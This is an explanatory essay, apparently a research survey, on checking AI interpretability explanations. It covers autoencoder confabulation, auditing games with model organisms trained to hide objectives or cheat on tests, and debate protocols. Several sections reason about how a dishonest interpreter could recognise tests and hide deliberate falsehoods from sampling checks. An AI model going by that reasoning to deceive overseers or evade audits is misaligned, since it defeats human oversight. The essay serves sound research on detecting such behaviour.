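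The researchers also ran causal tests. In one, a prompt offered Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's explanations, then used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited versions into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the subject network made odd answers much more common, and worked better than adding a random vector. This is stronger evidence than a high FVE, because the edit contained no instruction to write odd numbers. A similar edit, which replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" as the planned rhyme, worked only about half the time.

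To look for hidden codes, they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The FVE fell only a little, so the reconstructor wasn't relying on exact wording. But the swapped labels in the toy example would also pass this test, because paraphrasing or translating a wrong label preserves its wrong meaning.

The researchers acknowledge that the explanations make many false claims about the text, and that the rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true, so they advise reading for themes. They could only check claims about the input text, not claims about what the model was thinking. The verbaliser might also infer things that the activation does not contain, or omit some of what it contains.

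### Nearly the same reconstruction from false statements

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a robustness study from that summer that tested how much depends on the warm start. The study ran Anthropic's released code on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, with 20,000 documents instead of the usual 100,000. Only Claude's descriptions varied between runs.

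In one run, every description ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed this sentence from all explanations within the first 100 of about 780 steps. The sentence used up limited tokens and, because it never varied, gave the reconstructor no information. In another run, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its descriptions. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of the explanations mentioned the city. So training does remove content that is useless for reconstruction.

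It did not remove content that was false but useful. For the third run, the researchers asked Claude for statements that were related to the text but untrue. The final FVE was 0.68, almost as high as the 0.70 in an ordinary run. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged explanations of 1,000 new texts and found 99.3% of their statements implausible. Even in the ordinary run, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

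"Plausible" here means true of the text. Nobody could check whether a statement was true of the model's internal computation. The false explanations still contained some information. Even when Claude was supposed to invent everything, it nearly always correctly quoted the last words of the text, which matter a great deal for reconstruction. A verbaliser trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's descriptions, which covers those words, reached an FVE of 0.67. A few true details may therefore have accounted for most of the score. The false statements may also have varied with the text in a pattern the reconstructor could learn.

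After a reader asked about a more mechanical warm start, the researchers had a verbaliser begin by trying to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. It did this badly, with an FVE of 0.19 compared with 0.35 for an ordinary start. After reinforcement learning it reached 0.67, the same as a new ordinary run. Its explanations were invented passages, often with roughly the right tone or subject. The researchers called this a quick experiment and did not have much confidence in it, but it fits the main result that very different kinds of text can produce almost the same reconstruction.

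The percentages may not carry over to larger models. In the study's comparison, Anthropic's verbaliser for Opus 4.6 is correct about 64% of the time on themes, 28% on named entities and 24% on details. Its FVE is 0.61, lower than in any of the study's three main comparisons, so a higher FVE does not show that a verbaliser is more truthful.

### More useful and less truthful

Lek and colleagues retrained these autoencoders on three open models and separately assessed properties that the FVE combines. One judge answered questions from the explanation alone, another compared each claim with the source text, and a third looked for bad writing. The first judge also had to distinguish near-identical cases. If the source says that Alice lent Bob a book, an explanation gets credit only for making clear who lent the book to whom.

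The explanations became more useful but less truthful during training. The FVE correlated with an index of unsupported claims and writing defects at between 0.78 and 0.96. For the four autoencoders that Anthropic released, the judge could pick the real continuation of a text from ten options at least 96.6% of the time, yet more than three quarters of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text.

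One of their examples helps explain how both can be true. The source text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation's guesses are "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but the explanation still earns credit for reconstruction because it conveys that the text is about someone's real name, and two of the guesses sound a bit like that name.

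Anthropic found that the rate of false claims stayed flat, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose, perhaps because they used different models and judges. An unsupported claim can also be true, since the activation may contain a prediction about words that have not appeared yet.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed one claim at a time in the released Qwen autoencoder's explanations and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the general subject, so a good reconstruction is very weak evidence that any particular detail is correct.

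### New texts and new scorers

The simplest remedy is to draw the test texts after the explanation is final. This removes the luck that selection adds, and a checker can do it without understanding the explanation. Using texts that the interpreter has not seen is not enough if developers repeatedly use them to choose between candidates, because the choice fits the explanation to those texts. A new draw also does not make a score precise, since van der Ben and colleagues found unstable rankings on held-out texts.

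A held-out scorer can catch an explanation that suits only the original scorer. The best evidence comes from Dingeto's experiments with small artificial texts, where he knew what was true. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, false statements that the reconstruction depended on. He then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbaliser's output. On the parts of the text that carried codes, the share of statements the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True statements kept their influence, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse.

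Using a second scorer works less well if the two scorers have similar weaknesses. Two language models may both score "The phrase 'so far'" higher than a more accurate explanation with three conditions. Using a larger model from another developer would help, but only a test on explanations already known to be true could show whether it applies such conditions correctly.

Dingeto also tried rewarding the verbaliser directly for claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward went up, but his separate check of individual claims showed no improvement. The verbaliser had merged and rearranged sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted. A check used in training can become another score to fit, so developers need to keep at least one check out of training.

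### Rival hypotheses

An agent can also try to refute its explanations instead of refining them. For example, it could test "the word 'stop'" against "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" by writing a sentence about a bus stop. Only the first hypothesis predicts activation on that sentence, so the agent can choose between them by checking the subject network's real activation.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a system that works this way. For each hypothesis, an agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then runs them through the network. It ranks the hypotheses on seven measures and uses the weakest results to propose revisions. If two quite different hypotheses do about equally well, it reports both.

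In one case, revising the explanation fixed an error. The original explanation of a feature was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology, and texts written from it activated the feature no differently from the controls. The revised explanation was about informal French, and texts written from it activated the feature far more than the controls did. In another case, "terms related to medical research" was expanded into a description of pharmacology, geometry and Spanish word forms. All the revisions of that explanation ranked below the original.

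The headline result is less convincing. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the interpreter, a revised explanation ranked first for 79.2% of features and the original for 20.8%. But each original was compared with four revisions, so if all five explanations were equally good and their scores varied independently, the original would rank first 20% of the time by chance. The original ranked first for 16.7% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, which is also within the range of chance for 60 features, and for 36.6% with GPT-4o mini.

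The revisions may still have been real improvements. They were probably similar to one another, and if all four were identical, luck alone would give them a combined win rate of 50%, not 80%. But the win rate can't show whether the revisions were better, because the measures used to rank the explanations had also guided the revisions. Comparing the explanations on new texts, with a scorer that wasn't used in the revisions, would be fairer.

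### Several unlike scores

Using several scores helps if they have different weaknesses, but Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's seven measures overlap. Four of them rely on a language model's judgement, and two others summarise the same activations in different ways. Intervention tests are available but do not affect the ranking by default.

Their version of fuzzing highlights one or two random words in a text that activates the feature and counts how often a language model accepts them as the cause. A precise explanation should lead the model to reject most of these words, which lowers the explanation's score.

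Averaging scores from different kinds of tests makes them much less useful, because an agent can offset a bad result on one test with slightly better results on the others. Lek and colleagues used separate judges and found that false claims became more common while the explanations became more useful, which a single average could have hidden. All three judges were the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, given different information, so they may have missed the same errors.

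### Changing what training rewards

Lek and colleagues also changed the reward. Ordinary reconstruction depends only on the average of the activations that fit an explanation. Suppose an activation points north, south, east or west with equal probability. The explanation "east or west" rules out half the options, but east and west average to zero, so the best guess is no better than it would be without the explanation. Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation. Knowing that north and south are impossible now helps the reconstructor, so the verbaliser is rewarded for ruling them out.

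On the same three models, the new reward produced explanations that were about as useful as before, but 61–73% of their claims were still unsupported or contradicted, down from 78–84% with ordinary training. Lek and colleagues note that the new reward does not guarantee truth either.

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, trains the subject network with extra linear outputs that must predict chosen facts, which keeps those facts easy to read from the activations. In the artificial experiments, new verbalisers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, they stated them correctly only 44–46% of the time. But a separate linear classifier could check the statements against the activation, and it ranked a true statement above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. Developers have to choose the facts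 in advance, so the classifier cannot check claims about anything they left out.

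## Testing the interpreter where the answer is known

Dingeto could check his verbalisers' statements because he had made the texts himself. Researchers can run the same kind of check with whole networks. They train a network to have a hidden trait, give it to an interpreter that hasn't been told the trait, and compare the interpreter's report with the trait they planted. They call the network a *model organism* and the exercise an *auditing game*.

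This suits a weak checker because nobody has to follow the interpreter's reasoning. Someone who knows no meteorology can still count how often a forecaster was right about rain. The argument from such a track record to trust goes like this:

1. The interpreter finds the truth in networks whose secrets people planted.
2. The networks people care about are similar to these in the ways that matter.
3. The interpreter behaves the same way on both.
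4. So its reports on the other networks are about as reliable as its record.

### One secret, four teams

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes an auditing game that used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, explain how it was trained. It was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as a preference against advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

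The secret is the network's goal, which is to do whatever it believes a reward model would score highly. The other five preferences help test for this goal, because a network that had only learned 47 separate habits would not be expected to act on them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. One of their techniques was to inspect the features of a sparse autoencoder. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes at this task relied crucially on access to the training data, which contained the invented study. An auditor looking for a goal that nobody planted might have no such document to find.

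Four attempts on one network are also too few to estimate a success rate, and a team can't repeat the test once it knows the secret. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with AI agents later in 2025. Their agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the network, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the study. The autoencoder may have been little more than an indirect way to search the training data.

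### Fifty-six networks

For AuditBench, which has many more secrets, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, each in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They instilled each behaviour by training the model on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. The models often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, either with examples of evasive answers alone or with a tougher method that also penalised them for doing so.

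The interpreter was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the network and usually had one extra tool. At the end it listed ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if a language model judged that at least one of them matched the planted one. The table gives the share of successful runs for some of the tools. In the three rows that mention a helper, a second model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent.

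| Tool in addition to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the network continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the network write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the network's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the network towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools used the network's internals. Tools that used activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the networks that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about four percentage points on networks trained with the tougher method.

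Some failures happened after a tool had found good evidence. One network cheated on programming tasks by writing answers that worked only on the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the format of programming-contest problems, but the agents went on asking general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. Steering towards honesty had a different problem, which was that it often made networks confess to faults they didn't have, so the agents wasted time on false leads.

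In one case, the agent identified a network's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with a sparse autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 without it. However, two of the prompting tools found the bias in 15 of 16 runs, and the network was one of 12 that the researchers had used while developing their tools.

These rates are closer to recall than to precision, because a successful run can include nine wrong guesses. That is fine for comparing tools, but a checker who has to act on a report needs to know how often a single claim is right. All 56 networks have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark also doesn't measure how often the agent would report one in a network that has none. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model. A more capable interpreter could do much better, but its accuracy would have to be measured separately.

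### Audits without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents the network trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, along with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. They trained the autoencoder on general text that did not include the study, but it started as a copy of the network, so it had already learned from those documents.

An agent won if it found that the network had learned that its habits exploited documented faults in reward models. In a typical win, the agent got the network to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the autoencoder's explanations of the reply, which described adding chocolate as a known reward-model bias. For agents that could not search the training data, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a win rate of 12–15% with the autoencoder and under 3% without it, even when the agent had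 other interpretability tools.

This is a clear improvement on a hard task, but at least 85% of the audits still failed, and Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment. Knowing the answer may also have helped the researchers set up the test. They trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned individual habits but not reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown goal would not know which layer to use, and would have to train autoencoders on several layers or risk choosing the wrong one.

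Deciding whether a report matches the known answer still takes some judgement. The researchers found that the grader from earlier work gave too little credit for evidence from inside the network. They changed its instructions until it agreed with two of the authors on 22 reports, then used it for every run. This step is still much easier than the audit, because someone who knows about the invented study can read a report and see whether it describes the right motive.

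Shone and Dunlap looked for planted behaviours in individual neurons, by comparing each neuron in a trained network with the same neuron before the training. They tried this on three kinds of model organism:

- networks with a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular input triggers
- networks with emergent misalignment, which behave badly in general after training on one narrow kind of bad example
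- networks that had picked up a preference from seemingly unrelated data, which is called subliminal learning

The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and comparing the network with an earlier copy led to methods that find them from the weights. But the comparison needs a copy from before the network had the behaviour, which is easy to get when researchers plant the behaviour at a known point. If a goal formed gradually during ordinary training, the earlier copy would also differ from the later one in many other ways.

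### Planted secrets may be easier to find

Researchers usually plant a trait by narrow training, in which a large share or all of the examples concern that trait. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) report in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that the effects can be visible even when the network processes unrelated text. They ran networks on 10,000 ordinary texts before and after narrow training and averaged the change in activations on the first few tokens.

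One network had learned false facts about baking cakes, and the words that best matched this average change for it included "culinary". When the researchers added the change to the network's activations and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about a method for baking cakes.

Using this evidence, an agent running on GPT-5 identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 model organisms. The best agent without the evidence did so for 39%, even though it was allowed ten times as many queries to the networks. Minder and colleagues suspect that the evidence comes from overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, for example, the network can do better in training by representing cakes all the time.

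Broad training, such as training a language model to be a chat assistant, left few traces or none. Mixing ordinary text into the narrow training data removed most of the traces. With equal amounts of the two, no agent averaged more than 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 means naming the general topic.

In some models, however, mixing also weakened the planted trait, which could make the trait harder to find with any method. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks in two small models: the false facts about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that versions of the same quirk showed up about equally often.

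How easy the quirk was to find still varied a great deal. The most realistic of their methods worked the quirk into the data for a normal stage of the model's training, which often made it harder to find. It was generally much harder to find in new networks trained on the answers of networks that already had a quirk. Otherwise, no training method made quirks consistently easier or harder to find across quirks, models and interpretability techniques. The models had only about a billion weights, so the size of these effects could differ in larger ones.

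AuditBench provides similar evidence. The average success rate across the tools was 51.3% on networks trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, but 22.2% on networks trained on conversations and given the tougher version. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. If two choices by the same researchers can cut the success rate by more than half, moving from planted traits to natural ones could easily matter as much.

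*How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a good model organism should reliably show its planted behaviour and be as capable as the kind of network it stands in for. According to its comparison of earlier studies, Marks and colleagues reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but not whether the network's general ability was intact or its activations looked natural.

A record on planted secrets could also be too pessimistic. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their networks not to confess, whereas a network with a naturally acquired goal might describe it when asked. But people can only plant secrets they can describe. If a highly capable network had a goal that no person could put into words, no planted case would resemble it, and a weak checker would need the interpreter's help most in that situation.

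Natural faults whose cause is later found would be better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that the network persistently represented the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and later found such examples in the data.

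Nobody had planted this fault, and the training data supported the explanation independently of the interpreter. But this is a single success that the researchers chose to report, and a mistaken guess about someone's language is very different from a hidden goal. A useful record would include every such explanation the interpreter gave and how many were wrong.

### An interpreter that recognises the test

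Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor because it lacked knowledge of the paper by Marks and colleagues. A model trained on that paper might detect the chocolate in the recipes and produce the answer from memory, without investigating. Its report would be true, but its success would not be evidence of how well it would do on an unfamiliar network.

AuditBench has a similar weakness as a test of future interpreters. All its networks play the role of a fictitious model called PRISM-4, from a company called Nexus Research, and a system prompt gives them this name during the audit. An interpreter that has read about AuditBench could recognise the name and choose its answer from the 14 published behaviours.

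Testing with new secrets prevents an interpreter from remembering the answer. It also helps if developers have tuned their tools to the old secrets, because results on those would partly reflect the tuning. But an interpreter could still work out that someone planted a secret, perhaps from the same traces that Minder and colleagues found.

This matters most for deliberate falsehoods. An interpreter could report accurately whenever it suspects people already know the answer, and misreport only when it thinks they don't. Its test record would be perfect even if all its reports on the networks people care about were false. This failure is hypothetical, but a track record can't rule it out unless the interpreter fails to recognise some of the tests.

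### What 200 correct answers would establish

Suppose an interpreter solves 200 of 200 planted cases. If its true error rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is $(1-p)^{200}$. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{200}=0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p=1-0.05^{1/200}\approx 0.015$$

A checker who finds no errors in 200 cases with known answers can be fairly confident that the interpreter's error rate is below about 1.5%. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. One error in 200 raises the bound to about 2.35%.

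The bound on the failure rate assumes independent cases, and repeated runs on similar networks aren't independent. If an interpreter solved every AuditBench run with one tool, it would have 896 successes, 16 on each of 56 networks. Treating every run as independent would give a bound of 0.3%, while counting each network once gives 5.2%. The networks include four versions for each behaviour. If an interpreter that can find a behaviour in one version can always find it in the other three, there are only 14 independent cases, and the bound is 19%.

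The bound also applies only to cases drawn from the same population as the tests. Suppose 90% of the networks that people care about are like the planted ones, and the other 10% have a kind of goal that nobody has planted. The tests provide no information about that 10%, so the interpreter could be wrong about all of them. The bound on the overall error rate is then 0.9 × 1.5% + 10%, or about 11%. Another thousand planted cases would reduce the first term but not the 10%.

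The same kind of calculation applies to an interpreter that misreports whenever it thinks it can get away with it. Let $m$ be the share of tests that it fails to recognise and would want to misreport. The chance that it still gets all 200 right is

$$(1-m)^{200}$$

If the dishonest interpreter recognises every test, $m$ is 0 and it is certain to get a perfect record, as a perfectly honest and accurate interpreter would. A perfect record is then no evidence of honesty. If $m$ is 1%, the dishonest interpreter has a 13% chance of a perfect record. If $m$ is 5%, the chance is about 1 in 28,000.

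So the disguise doesn't have to be very good. If even one test in twenty passes for a real case, 200 correct answers are strong evidence that the interpreter is not of this kind. But those tests must also contain something that the interpreter would hide in a real case. An interpreter that would conceal another network's plan to escape human control might still report a preference for Italian food, and a thousand tests about food would then leave $m$ at 0, even if it recognised none of them as tests.

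A checker can roughly estimate how well the planted networks are disguised by mixing them with ordinary ones and asking a model to pick out the planted ones. The best model for this would be the interpreter itself, since the checker needs to know whether the interpreter can recognise them, but a dishonest interpreter could answer wrongly on purpose.

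## What a weaker checker can confirm

Where planted cases can't settle whether an interpreter is right, a checker has to judge its claim directly, across a capability gap. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measure this gap in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. If the stronger player is $g$ points ahead, the weaker one wins with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{g/400}}$$

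so a gap of 400 points leaves the weaker player about one win in eleven.

Many researchers believe that checking an answer is easier than finding it. If so, a checker could check the work of a much more capable interpreter, though its odds are poor if the two tasks are equally hard. How much easier checking is depends on what the interpreter claims.

### Factors, chess positions and circuits

Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by hand could mean trying every prime up to 83, but anyone who is told the answer is 83 × 97 can check it with one multiplication. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives a more extreme case, the product of two 1,000-digit primes, whose factors are practically impossible to find but take a split second to check. The check works equally well whether the person who supplies the factors is brilliant, lucky or dishonest.

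A weaker checker can also confirm a counterexample to an explanation. Finding one might take thousands of attempts, but checking it takes only one run of the network.

A chess engine's evaluation is harder to check. Suppose an engine rates a position as winning for White and a club player can't see why, because the tree of moves and replies behind the rating is far too big to read. The player could take Black and lose to the engine, but would probably lose from an equal position too. It would be fairer to have two copies of the engine play each other from that position. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes this for Go, where even a novice can count the score at the end. The checker can tell who won without understanding any of the moves, but one game isn't proof, because both copies may have missed the same good move.

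A long explanation of a circuit has no final score for a checker to confirm. It might have 200 steps, such as "these neurons detect a negation and pass it to those neurons", and a conclusion that depends on all of them. If each step is 99% likely to be true, independently of the others, the chance that all 200 are true is only 13%. So a checker could find every step plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. If exactly one step is false, a checker who reads 20 at random has a 10% chance of reading it, and might not recognise it as false. A program could check all the steps if they were formal mathematics, but most explanations of circuits are in ordinary language.

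### Is checking easier than finding?

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who was working on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI, argues that checking work is usually easier than producing it. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. His most precise example is NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. A paper typically takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

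That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Reviewers who tend to overlook the same flaws can also agree and be wrong. Still, the example shows that reviewers learn something real about a long piece of work from a short review.

Leike gives exceptions to his claim that evaluation is easier than generation. Shoppers can't tell whether a nutritional supplement contains what the label claims, because that takes laboratory equipment, and the market is full of poor products. If reviewers aren't allowed to run a piece of code, rewriting it could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. An explanation of a feature is often like the supplement, because a reader who relies on a false one may never notice anything wrong.

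The main objection to the general claim is that its evidence comes from problems that are easy to check. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of these are very slow to solve. This is not evidence about problems outside the class. For example, writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. Everyday examples may have a similar selection bias, since people prefer to delegate work they can check.

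Defenders of the claim have two good replies. First, a checker can refuse hard cases. Someone who asks for a program that stops can insist on one that obviously stops, and send back anything else. Second, it is hard to tell whether software has a security hole but usually easy to confirm one that somebody else has found, so a second AI system could search for holes.

These replies work better for rejecting explanations than for accepting them. "This feature never affects answers about safety" is a claim about every possible input. One counterexample refutes it, but a checker who has confirmed and fixed every reported flaw still doesn't know whether others remain. Refusing hard cases would also leave the hardest parts of a network unexplained, and those may be the parts people most need to understand.

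### When the interpreter chooses where to be wrong

If an interpreter's mistakes are unintentional, and so not designed to get past the checker, a competent checker can estimate the error rate from a random sample. For example, if 5% of a million explanations are false, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 50 false ones.

A dishonest interpreter could falsify just 50 explanations in the whole million, pick the ones that matter most, and word them so that the checker is unlikely to notice. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 includes at least one of them is

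$$1-\left(1-\frac{50}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{1000}\approx 0.049$$

or about 5%. To have a 95% chance, the checker would have to read about 58,000 explanations, which would take nearly six months of full-time work at one a minute. Even then, the checker would have to recognise the falsehood on sight. A checker who recognised only half of them would need to read about twice as many.

Finding no errors in a sample of 1,000 is evidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%, which rules out widespread carelessness. But 0.3% of a million is 3,000, so the full set could still contain 50 deliberate falsehoods.

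Checking would be much more effective if the checker could narrow the search. If all 50 were among 10,000 known candidates, a random sample of 1,000 candidates would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one. But choosing the candidates is difficult. Searching the explanations for words like "deception" would miss a feature for deceiving users if the interpreter had described it as a feature for punctuation. The checker needs a measurement that doesn't depend on the interpreter, such as how much switching off each feature changes the network's answers to sensitive questions.

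The falsehood may also rely on something the checker has never heard of. Leike mentions that someone can plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the randomness used in training. A reviewer who doesn't know this could read the training code carefully and find nothing wrong. High scores don't rule out a falsehood either, since *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín, 2025) showed that interpreter and scorer models can jointly keep scores high while misleading a reader.

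### Debate between two interpreters

If the checker can't find the flaws, an equally capable rival might. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way of training AI systems to give honest answers that people can't check directly. It works as follows:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A judge, who may be much less capable, reads the debate and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
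5. Training rewards each system for winning, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose interpreter A explains a feature as "the word 'stop'" and interpreter B explains it as "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'". A presents ten texts in which the feature fires strongly, but they fit both explanations. B replies that the feature doesn't fire on "The bus stop is closed". If A disputes this, the judge only has to run that sentence and check the feature's activation, because B has already found the test case.

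The debate is harder to judge if A claims that the network uses the feature to assess how determined the user is. B might argue that strengthening the feature should then make the network describe users as more determined. A can accept that test or explain why the prediction doesn't follow. The judge can settle the argument if it eventually reaches something the judge can test. Otherwise, the judge may choose whichever side sounds better.

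Irving and colleagues base their argument for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The arguments and replies about an answer may form an enormous tree, but a debate follows a single path through it, and each side steers towards the other's weakest point. Their example is counting primes. Suppose debater A claims that there are 78,498 primes below a million, and gives a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and debater B picks out a wrong one. A then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

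They also prove that a judge who can do only quick computations can use a debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in many board games. Checking a single answer without a debate reaches only NP. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that, for any problem debate can decide, the number of queries the judge makes to the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

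The 2018 theorem assumes that both sides play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge judges the last step correctly. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people might not be good enough judges. Someone who already believes a false statement may not give it up, and a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long may depend on concepts the judge has never encountered.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment in which a model had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% when two debaters chose them. This shows that competition can bring out useful evidence, but not that a judge can follow a difficult argument, because the debaters only revealed pixels and couldn't lie about them.

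### Flaws that neither side can find

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates, many about physics problems, with human debaters and judges. In *Debate update* (2020), they report that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong but where neither can find the error. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that it has factors without revealing what they are. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but can't say which without factoring the number. The dishonest debater can then claim that the honest debater's proof also contains a mistake that is impossible to locate.

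Barnes and Christiano didn't think this case would defeat debate, because a judge could learn why the fast test is more trustworthy. The physics arguments worried them more. In those, a dishonest debater could pick a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and about as likely to be true as false if the answer were wrong. By doing this many times, the debater could build a long argument from steps that all look reasonable, though some are false. Barnes and Christiano found no obvious way to distinguish such arguments from honest ones, which can also be long and depend on every step.

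The theorem is much less promising when the debaters have limited computing power, because the judge can then essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify in full with the resources they have. A capable interpreter's real reason for a conclusion may also be short in its own concepts but enormously long in human ones. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version people can judge may be too long for the AI system to write down.

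A rival interpreter might be confident, from experience with thousands of similar networks, that the explanation of the 200-step circuit is wrong, without being able to say which step fails. Leike's answer to such cases is to reject any work that rests on an intuition without evidence, even when the intuition is right. That rule is safe, but a checker who followed it would also reject true explanations, possibly many of them.

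### Asking for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into a few sub-claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on smaller and smaller claims, and human judgement decides the last one. If the prover named the right direction, its reward grows with the size of the estimator's error.

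Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover probably picks a true one, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the same thing happens in the next round, the estimator is off by about 0.01. The prover therefore gains little from hiding a flaw that it can't find either.

The main theorem has two parts. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can win if it has a stable argument whose sub-claims it can all answer correctly. An argument is stable if small changes in its sub-claims' probabilities can't have a large effect on the conclusion. *Soundness*, which needs neither assumption, means that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low, using not much more computing power than the prover. An unstable argument therefore loses even if it is true, because the protocol can't distinguish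 it from a false one. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability, which had caused an error in the original proof.

A number $\rho$ measures stability. If each sub-claim has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most $\rho\epsilon$ of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are. An explanation in which all $q$ steps must hold is much more fragile. Its $\rho$ is $q$, because an error in any one step is enough to make the conclusion wrong. The protocol saves a lot of work only when $\rho$ is much smaller than the number of sub-claims, so it would help least with explanations like the 200-step circuit.

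The estimator's work also grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims in each round. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so the prover has to divide its argument into small groups of sub-claims.

Even under ideal conditions, the guarantee covers only average accuracy. Under a second theorem, the prover answers correctly with a probability of more than $1-5\epsilon$ if training reaches the right kind of equilibrium and suitable arguments exist for nearly all questions. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1%, that would allow up to 5,000 false explanations in a million. Guaranteeing fewer than 50 would require an $\epsilon$ of 0.001%.

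### What happened with real judges

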